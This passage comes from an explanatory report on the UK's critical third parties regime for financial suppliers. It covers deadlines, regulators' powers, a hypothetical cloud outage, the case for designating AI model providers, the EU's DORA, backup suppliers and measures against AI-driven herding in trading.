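The companies' duties began on the day the designations took effect, but the regulators gave them more time for some of the larger tasks.

| Duty | Deadline for the first four companies |
|---|---|
| Follow the fundamental rules and report incidents | 13 July 2026 |
| Submit an interim self-assessment | 13 October 2026 |
| Finish the first maps of systemic services | 13 July 2027 |
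| Carry out the first scenario tests | 13 July 2027 |
| Have a playbook in place and complete the first exercise with customers | 13 July 2027 |

By early December 2026, only the first two deadlines had passed. The regulators get an early picture of each company's weaknesses from the interim self-assessment, and accept that a company may not yet be able to show that it meets every rule. Companies don't have to share the interim self-assessment with customers, so a bank can't use it to decide whether it needs a better backup and will have to wait for the first annual version.

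If one of the four companies had a serious outage this winter, it would have to report the outage, but its maps and playbook might not be finished. All four probably had recovery plans long before the Treasury designated them, and the rules allow them to adapt those plans instead of writing new ones. Some contracts will take longer to change, because companies can wait until the first suitable renewal date to make them comply.

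The regulators will spend the first year of oversight mainly learning how resilient the companies are. After that, they will review each company every year, write to it about the most serious risks and say what they want it to do. The regulators expect the company's senior decision-makers to reply with a plan.

### What the regulators can and can't do

The Act gives the regulators several powers over designated companies.

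- **Information.** They can require documents from the company and others connected with it, including its parent.
- **Outside experts.** They can commission a report from a "skilled person", such as a specialist in cyber security.
- **Investigations.** They can investigate suspected breaches and, with a warrant, enter premises.
- **Directions.** They can order the company to do something or to stop doing it.
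- **Public criticism.** They can publish a statement that the company has broken the rules.
- **Bans and conditions.** If the company has broken the rules, they can restrict its services to financial firms or ban them altogether.

Section 18 doesn't let the regulators fine the companies. The ban appears to be the strongest penalty, and the regulators can use it only if doing so won't threaten financial stability. The Treasury designates a company because disruption to its services could threaten that stability, so the regulators almost certainly couldn't suddenly cut off every bank that uses AWS. They could more realistically stop a provider from taking on new financial customers or impose conditions on a particular service.

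Public criticism may matter more to these companies than to most suppliers. Banks have to assess the reliability of their providers, so a formal statement that a provider had broken resilience rules could lose it customers. That threat is weaker if switching providers would be slow and expensive.

Directions are the most flexible power, because a regulator can issue one before anything has gone wrong. The regulator has to give its reasons and let the company respond, and the company can appeal to a tribunal. In an emergency, a direction can take effect immediately.

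Corporate structure could make directions harder to use. The regulators can demand information from a designated company's parent, but can give directions only to the designated company. The Treasury designated European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a US parent controls the software that needs fixing, the regulators have to rely on the subsidiary to get it fixed. The rules require the subsidiary to take reasonable steps to get group companies in its supply chain to cooperate.

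### An outage under the rules

Suppose that at 9 a.m. one of the four providers makes a faulty change to a database service. Thirty UK banks and insurers lose some of their systems, and two large banks can't send payments. The provider has set a four-hour limit on disruption to this service.

The provider opens its playbook, calls in the right staff and starts to undo the change. It also has to decide whether this is an incident it must report. Any outage longer than the four-hour limit counts as serious, but the provider shouldn't wait until 1 p.m. to make that judgement. If the problem already needs urgent attention from senior staff or specialists, that is a strong sign that it is serious.

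The provider must send a first report "as soon as is practicable" and should put speed before detail. The rules set no deadline in hours. By 9.40 the provider tells the banks and regulators which service has failed, what it knows about the cause and when it expects to recover. It also sends the regulators the names of the affected firms.

This list of names could be very useful. After the 2025 AWS outage, public estimates of how many people were affected varied enormously. With the list, the regulators in this example know within an hour that two large banks are in trouble for the same reason. The list may still be incomplete, because the provider might not know about a bank that uses its cloud only through another software company.

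Meanwhile, the banks have to keep their important services running. Those with a working copy of their systems elsewhere switch to it. The two large banks send their most urgent payments by another route, tell customers what is happening and report the disruption to their own supervisors. Many cloud contracts divide responsibility between the provider and the customer. If the provider offered a second region and a bank chose not to set it up, the bank has to deal with the consequences.

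The regulators assess the report and decide how to respond. They can't repair the database themselves, but in a major disruption they can use the Authorities' Response Framework, through which the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury coordinate their actions. If they suspect an attack, they can bring in the National Cyber Security Centre.

At 1 p.m. the service is still down and the provider has exceeded its limit, so it sends an update. A false rumour that one of the banks has run out of money is spreading online. The provider's playbook should cover rumours about the incident, and a clear public statement that the cause is a technical fault could help stop customers panicking.

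With the payment deadline approaching, the Bank of England could direct the provider to restore the two banks' payment systems first. Other customers, such as a retailer whose website is down, might have to wait longer. If the Bank gives the direction to reduce a threat to financial stability, the provider does not have to pay damages for following it in good faith. But the Bank needs to know which systems the payments depend on, and the provider's engineers may already have found a faster order for the repairs.

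The service returns at 3 p.m. and the banks send the remaining payments on time. The provider tells everyone that the incident is over, and normally has 30 working days to submit a final report, which must explain the root causes, what the provider will change, how likely the fault is to happen again and what affected firms could do better. The provider sends the report to the regulators and those firms but does not have to publish it.

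The regulators assume that some incidents are inevitable, so an outage doesn't prove that the provider broke the rules. If the provider properly tested the change that caused the outage and had a sensible plan for undoing it, it may have met its duties. If it skipped the tests, the regulators could criticise it publicly or order it to change its procedures. They would consider how quickly it reported and fixed the problem.

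The regulators would judge the banks separately. A bank that had missed its payments because it had never tested its backup would have to answer for that to the PRA and the FCA, even though the provider caused the outage.

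## What the regime reaches and what other measures could do

The critical third parties regime can make a designated company's services fail less often and recover sooner. It doesn't limit how many banks use those services or make trading firms' AI models less alike. It therefore helps more when trouble starts with a failure at a designated company than when it starts with similar AI models at trading firms.

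| Source of trouble | What the regime can do | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Outage at a supplier | Make designated companies test, report and recover faster | The number of firms that lose the service |
| Flaw in shared software | Make designated companies fix flaws promptly and test the fixes | Open-source projects and smaller suppliers |
| Withdrawal of an AI model | Very little, because the Treasury has designated no stand-alone AI model provider | The government order itself |
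| Herding | Almost nothing | Similar models, similar data and borrowing |

In the earlier example, ten banks shared a supplier that failed on one day in 1,000, so all ten went down together about once every 2.7 years. If the regime halved the supplier's failures, all ten would still go down together, but only about once every 5.5 years. Faster recovery may help more. If an outage that starts at 9 a.m. lasts three hours instead of ten, the banks can still send their payments that day, and few other firms run short of cash.

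A more reliable supplier could also attract more customers. If five of the ten banks used it at first and the other five joined because of its improved record, outages would be rarer, but each would stop twice as many banks.

The regime only partly addresses software flaws. Regulators can ask AWS how it fixes its own database, but they can't order volunteers to repair a free encryption library. In July 2026 the Bank of England pointed to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten cyber rules for essential and digital services such as energy and telecoms. The bill would help with some suppliers outside the regime, but not with volunteer-run software projects.

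The regime can do almost nothing about herding, because many funds can get the same bad advice from an AI model even when it is online, secure and well tested.

### Nine companies but no AI model provider

The Treasury designated five more companies as critical third parties on 17 November 2026, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The five were BlackRock, Bloomberg, the trade processor Broadridge, and the payments technology firms Bottomline and Form3. This brought the total to nine. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models as well as renting out computing power, but none of the nine is a stand-alone model provider like OpenAI or Anthropic.

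The second round brought in companies that matter for trading. BlackRock sells other investors its Aladdin software for managing investments, and Bloomberg sells market data. The regulators can now press both to keep their systemic services running in a market crash, when investors most need to see their risks. But the rules don't require BlackRock's customers to receive varied assessments of risk. Many of them could still sell at the same time in response to the same risk warning, and making the software more resilient helps ensure that the warning reaches them all.

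#### Would OpenAI or Anthropic pass the test?

The legal test, again, is whether disruption to a company's services could threaten UK financial stability or confidence in the financial system.

Judging by the Cambridge survey, both companies probably have enough customers. The importance of their services is harder to show, because UK firms still make little use of AI agents in systemically important work. If OpenAI's service stopped during a working day, many bank staff would work more slowly, but payments would probably still go out.

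On this evidence, neither company clearly passes the test yet. That would change if several large banks came to depend on one company's model to screen payments, or to fix a dangerous flaw while attackers were exploiting it. A company could also meet the "confidence" part of the test without stopping any payments. For example, a faulty update might make several banks' chatbots wrongly tell customers that their accounts were empty, and customers might then rush to withdraw their money.

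#### The case for acting early

The best argument for designating a model provider soon is that the process is slow. It takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, and the first four companies then got another year to finish their maps and first tests. If the regulators recommended OpenAI for designation this month and the same timetable applied, the company might not finish its map and first tests until mid-2028.

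Bailey told the Treasury Committee in July that frontier models had a shelf life of only two or three months. At that rate, a company could replace its leading model six to nine times in the 18 months between a recommendation and the first tests. Regulators could not finish examining one model before the next arrived, so designation would have to improve how the company tests and releases models in general.

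Designation would also give the authorities information that a single bank can't easily demand. A designated provider would have to map the clouds its important services run on, test changes before making them, and name the affected firms after a serious incident. These requirements would help address the complaint that suppliers change models at short notice.

#### The case against

Opponents can reply that the law requires a threat to the financial system, not just popularity. The regulators also have nine companies to oversee and have barely started. Compliance would take a larger share of a new rival's income than of a large developer's. A small provider that had to meet the same rules as soon as banks began to rely on it might avoid financial customers, leaving banks with less choice.

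The regime is also a poor fit for open-weight models. If a bank runs DeepSeek's model on its own machines, DeepSeek isn't providing a service that could be interrupted. The PRA can still question the bank about the model, but designating DeepSeek would achieve little.

The regulators can prepare before this argument is settled. From 2027, financial firms will have to meet new requirements to report on their third parties, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). These reports should help regulators see which important services depend on which AI companies. The regulators could start talking to the largest model providers now, and recommend designating a provider once the reports show that its failure would stop an essential service. This would be much better than waiting for a serious outage to show that designation was needed.

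### AI models sold through a designated cloud

A bank can buy some AI models from a cloud provider instead of the developer, and this affects how much the regulators can see.

| How the bank gets its model | What the regime covers |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini through Google Cloud | The service, if it counts as systemic. The developer belongs to the same group. |
| Anthropic's Claude through AWS | AWS's service, if it counts as systemic. Anthropic is only a supplier to AWS. |
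| An OpenAI model directly from OpenAI | At most, the cloud that OpenAI uses |
| An open-weight model on the bank's own machines | Nothing, although the bank's own supervisors can ask about it |

If AWS's service for selling AI models counts as systemic, AWS has to manage the risk of relying on Anthropic. AWS should know what it needs from Anthropic and take reasonable steps to get its cooperation. But AWS can't order Anthropic to delay an update or keep an old model available unless their contract allows it. The authorities haven't said whether the rules cover this service.

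The regime leaves an even bigger gap around gradual errors. If an update makes a model overestimate borrowers' incomes, the service stays online and AWS may see nothing wrong. AWS can test the new version's speed and security, but only the bank can test whether it still processes that bank's loan applications correctly. To do so, the bank needs notice of the update and time with both versions.

### Foreign parents and foreign orders

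In July the Treasury designated European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the November round included BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., both US entities. The Treasury could therefore probably designate OpenAI's or Anthropic's main US company without needing a British subsidiary.

The regulators could then give that company directions, but would have trouble enforcing them if it had few staff or assets in the UK. Their main leverage would be the power to restrict its business with UK financial firms if it broke the rules. A ban would also hurt the banks that relied on the company.

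Designation couldn't have reversed the US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. It would have let UK regulators require Anthropic to say which financial firms had lost access and what it knew about when the models would return. They could also have asked it beforehand to plan for such an order. But if they had told it to restore the models, it would have had to break either UK rules or US law, and would almost certainly have obeyed the US government.

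The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets UK ministers forbid businesses in the UK from complying with some foreign trade controls. They used it in 1982, when the US tried to stop British companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Those companies were in Britain and had the equipment, whereas ministers have no similar control over an AI model whose weights are stored on servers in the US.

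Diplomacy might achieve more than a legal order. UK authorities can ask the US to give allied countries' banks notice of a withdrawal, or to let them keep using a model for defence while they replace it, but can't require the US to do either.

### What the main parties want

By early December the Treasury had met the Treasury Committee's end-of-year deadline for designating major cloud providers, but it had not designated stand-alone AI companies. At the Committee's July hearing, Bobby Dean asked whether the Bank had the staff and knowledge to hold suppliers to account. Nathanaël Benjamin answered that the PRA had entire divisions of specialists in operational resilience. His answer is more reassuring about cloud outages than about AI models, which need different expertise.

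In its July report, the Bank of England gave priority to putting the existing regime into operation and to the resilience of important suppliers below the threshold for designation. It also wanted firms to act on the cyber guidance they already had. Sarah Breeden called the regulators' approach to the designated companies "proportionate", a word the Treasury also uses.

The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its former executives, to study how AI would change financial services for consumers. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concluded that the existing framework was sound but called for "systemic oversight of model providers and shared infrastructure" and wanted the FCA to consider new powers over harm that spreads across firms. Mills reasoned that shared suppliers, automation and complexity spread one firm's problem to all the others, and that "none of it is visible firm by firm".

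Mills therefore recommended that the FCA itself use AI to look for patterns across firms. This could help catch the gradual errors that no single bank notices. It would cost money, and firms would have to supply good data almost continuously. The FCA would also need to use different models from those used by the firms it oversees, to avoid the shared blind spots that Danielsson describes.

In its response, the FCA emphasised that its principles-based approach had been critical to keeping pace with AI. The review supports that approach but says it isn't enough for system-wide risks. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the FCA will, within three to six months, review which activities it regulates. The result could show how far the FCA accepts Mills's view of model providers.

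techUK, whose members include large cloud companies, wrote in November that UK financial services "don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", as Wraight reported. This is a reasonable view of outages. A bank that can move its payments to another supplier in an hour is safer than one that owns a single ageing data centre. But few banks have that much choice today, and a contract can't give a bank control over a foreign government.

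The designated companies publicly support the regime but have argued about its details. The regulators received 62 responses to their consultation on the rules. Providers wanted to limit compliance costs, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

On 24 November the regulators asked how they should charge fees for their oversight, with responses due by 19 January 2027. They also asked companies, including those that think they are likely to be designated, for figures on their income from systemic services. If fees rise with income, the largest cloud providers will pay the most, and they may pass some of the cost on to banks.

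### The EU's wider list

The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It combines rules for financial firms with oversight of their critical technology suppliers. Linklaters noted that EU authorities had designated 19 suppliers by the time the UK named its first four.

The EU list covers more of the layers of technology that banks rely on. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, it includes cloud companies, data centre operators, telecoms companies such as Orange, business software makers such as SAP, and IT services firms such as Tata Consultancy Services. The UK list has more companies that specialise in payments and investment. Neither the EU's 19 companies nor the UK's nine include a stand-alone AI model provider.

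| | UK regime | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Designated suppliers | 9 | 19 |
| Main tool for changing a supplier's conduct | Binding rules and directions | Recommendations |
| Money penalties for suppliers | None | Daily payments for obstructing the overseers |
| Last resort | Restrict the supplier's services to financial firms | National authorities can make firms suspend or end their use of it |

Under DORA, overseers can charge a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it withholds information or blocks an inspection, for up to six months. They can't impose this penalty on a supplier for rejecting their advice about its technology. A UK regulator can give a supplier a direct order about its technology, but can't fine it for ignoring the order.

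DORA also requires financial firms to consider concentration before they sign a contract for an important service. A bank has to assess whether it could replace the supplier and whether it already depends too heavily on that supplier. This addresses each bank's own concentration but doesn't limit how many banks can choose the same supplier.

The overlap between the lists could save work, since AWS, Google and Microsoft can give both sets of authorities much of the same evidence. Wraight reported that Bloomberg said after its UK designation that "a coherent global approach will be key". But a company could prepare one set of tests that satisfies every authority and misses a problem specific to UK payments.

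### What firms must already do

Two sets of PRA guidance put much of the responsibility on financial firms. The first, SS2/21, covers outsourcing and other third-party arrangements. Before a bank relies on a supplier for something important, it should check the supplier, secure rights to information and audits, find out about key subcontractors and plan how to leave. The plan should cover a sudden failure as well as an orderly move at the end of a contract.

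This guidance helps most with outages and withdrawn models, because banks have to consider a replacement before they need one. Following it mainly takes staff time and legal work, which is a heavier burden for small firms. Small firms also have little bargaining power, so a building society can ask a global cloud company for an audit but probably can't insist on special terms. It also can't tell from its own contract whether many of its competitors have chosen the same backup.

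The second set, SS1/23, covers the risk that a bank's models are wrong or that staff use them badly. Under it, banks should list their models, give the riskiest ones more scrutiny, have independent staff test them, and limit their use where testing reveals weaknesses. A bank should hold a supplier's model to the same standard as its own, which is hard when the supplier won't explain how the model works.

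SS1/23 could catch a faulty income estimate before it causes years of bad loans. It does less to limit herding, partly because it applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital, which leaves out hedge funds. Independent testing also checks whether a model works for one bank, so a model can pass at fifty firms and still make them all trade alike.

### Second suppliers and manual work

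The obvious protection against losing a supplier is a second supplier, but how well this works depends on what the two share. Suppose each AI model provider fails on one day in 200 because of its own faults, each cloud fails on one day in 1,000, and a provider is down whenever its cloud is.

| The bank's arrangement | How often it has no working model |
|---|---|
| One provider | About once every 5.5 months |
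| Two providers on the same cloud | About once every 2.7 years |
| Two providers on different clouds | About once every 76 years |

A second provider on the same cloud is well worth having, because most failures in this example are the provider's own. But it doesn't protect the bank from cloud failures, which also hit other banks at the same time. The 76-year figure is too optimistic in practice, because two clouds can share telecoms or software and the switch may not work. A bank should still ask both providers where their models run before it pays for a backup.

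It may not find much variety, because few cloud companies can supply the computing power that model providers need.

Form3, one of the companies designated in November, shows that a supplier can solve this problem for its customers. It runs its payments services on several clouds at the same time, so it doesn't have to start up a backup after a failure. With two clouds, each must be able to carry the whole load if the other fails, so the company needs twice the capacity it uses. With three, each needs to carry only half the load, so 1.5 times is enough, but engineers have to learn a third system and keep data consistent across all of them.

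A second supplier doesn't protect a bank from every problem, because two models may make the same mistake and one US order could withdraw both. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines is therefore a better backup against a withdrawal.

People are another backup, provided they still know how to do the work. If a bank's AI reads 2,000 loan applications a day and a person would take 20 minutes over each, replacing the AI completely would take about 95 people working seven-hour days. Few banks would pay that many people to be on standby, but ten trained people could handle the most urgent tenth, such as house purchases due to complete that week, while the other applications waited.

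The bank can test this by switching the AI off for a day. The test causes some delay and overtime, but unlike a written plan, it shows whether staff can find the right files and still have permission to approve loans. Staff can't check millions of card payments by hand, so the realistic fallback there is a simpler program with cautious rules.

### Stand-in facilities and joint exercises

A bank may need a separate emergency system for its most important services. In July 2026 the Bank of England raised two possibilities for systems critical to UK financial stability. One is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service. The other is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank reinstalls its systems on empty machines, away from its normal network.

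A stand-in system might let customers spend up to £200 from a recent copy of their balances while the main system is down. The bank would lose money if some customers had already spent their balances, but that may be less harmful than leaving everybody unable to buy food. A rebuild takes longer but is more useful after a cyber attack, when an ordinary backup may also contain the attacker's software.

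Both are expensive because a bank has to maintain them constantly, and it may never use them. A stand-in with last month's balances or an unpatched flaw could make things worse. Smaller firms could share one to save money, but they would then depend on another common supplier. The Bank also welcomed work by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, on a national cyber defence system that uses AI. It could help firms that can't afford their own, but they might all lose protection at once if it failed.

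Joint exercises can find problems that firms' individual tests miss. For example, thirty banks might each plan to rent 1,000 servers from the same backup cloud provider in an emergency, when it has only 10,000 free. Each plan would work when one bank tested it alone, but in an outage affecting all thirty, only ten would get their servers.

The Bank is adding AI scenarios to its tests and expects to put more weight on disruption that hits many firms and technology suppliers together. The tests mostly take up the time of senior staff and engineers at the participating firms. Their value depends on whether banks change their plans afterwards, and they are less realistic without the AI companies. Designated companies have to practise with their customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no such duty under the regime.

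### Making it easier to change clouds

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, concluded in July 2025 that the cloud market wasn't working well. AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK customers' cloud spending, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The CMA partly blamed technical obstacles and the fees providers charge for moving data out. It recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for the two companies.

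Lower fees and more compatible technology would make it cheaper for a bank to keep a second cloud ready, which is probably the main benefit for financial stability. Concentration would change much more slowly. Even if the switching rate tripled, at least 97% of customers would stay with their provider each year, and some of those who switched would move between the largest providers.

These remedies also have drawbacks. Investigations take years, and a provider that can't charge for moving data may raise its other prices. If all the clouds adopt the same open-source software so that customers can move easily between them, a flaw in that software could affect all of them.

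### Trading halts, limits and borrowing

Measures against herding have to work on trading itself. A trading halt gives investors time to check the news and buyers time to arrive, and UK trading venues must already be able to impose one. But a halt blocks people who need to sell for good reasons, and it doesn't stop margin calls, so a fund may have to sell other assets to meet them.

Badly designed trading halts can start the rush to sell that they are meant to prevent. In January 2016 China began to halt share trading after a 5% fall and close the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities dropped the rule. One likely reason for the early closures is that investors sold faster as prices approached the limit because they feared being locked in. AI agents could work out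 that risk faster than people. Halts also work better on an exchange than for gilts, which dealers and investors often trade directly with each other.

Limits on each firm's AI agents act earlier. UK rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, limit their orders and be able to cancel all orders at once. A firm could also cap how much an AI agent may buy or lose in a day, or require a person to approve large trades. These limits slow trading and cause firms to miss some profits.

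The limits shouldn't all be the same. If fifty funds tell their agents to sell after a 5% loss, the limit itself makes them sell together. Switching off every agent in a crash could also remove the ones that were buying. The Bank has asked whether regulators have the "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to contain this kind of collective behaviour. Without knowing which agents are buying and which are selling, regulators couldn't tell whether an emergency switch would slow the crash or make it worse.

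Limiting borrowing may be the most useful measure, because it works whatever causes the herding. In the repo market, a lender can apply a "haircut", which means lending less than the value of the gilts it takes as security. With no haircut, a fund can buy gilts almost entirely with borrowed money. With a 2% haircut, it needs at least £2 of its own for every £100 of gilts, and with a 5% haircut it needs at least £5. If AI models lead many funds to buy the same gilts and the price falls by 2%, a fund that put in £2 loses all of it, while a fund that put in £5 loses 40%.

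Stephen Blyth, an external member of the FPC who used to trade repo, told the Treasury Committee in July that he favoured a minimum haircut and thought hedge funds would bear the cost through slightly lower returns. Some firms had warned the Bank that a minimum haircut could instead raise borrowing costs and make gilts harder to trade. Benjamin added that the true cost depended on all the trades a fund makes, not just the repo. The Bank was still considering the firms' responses in July. A minimum haircut would let more funds survive a mistake shared by their AI models without having to sell assets, though it wouldn't make the models disagree more often.
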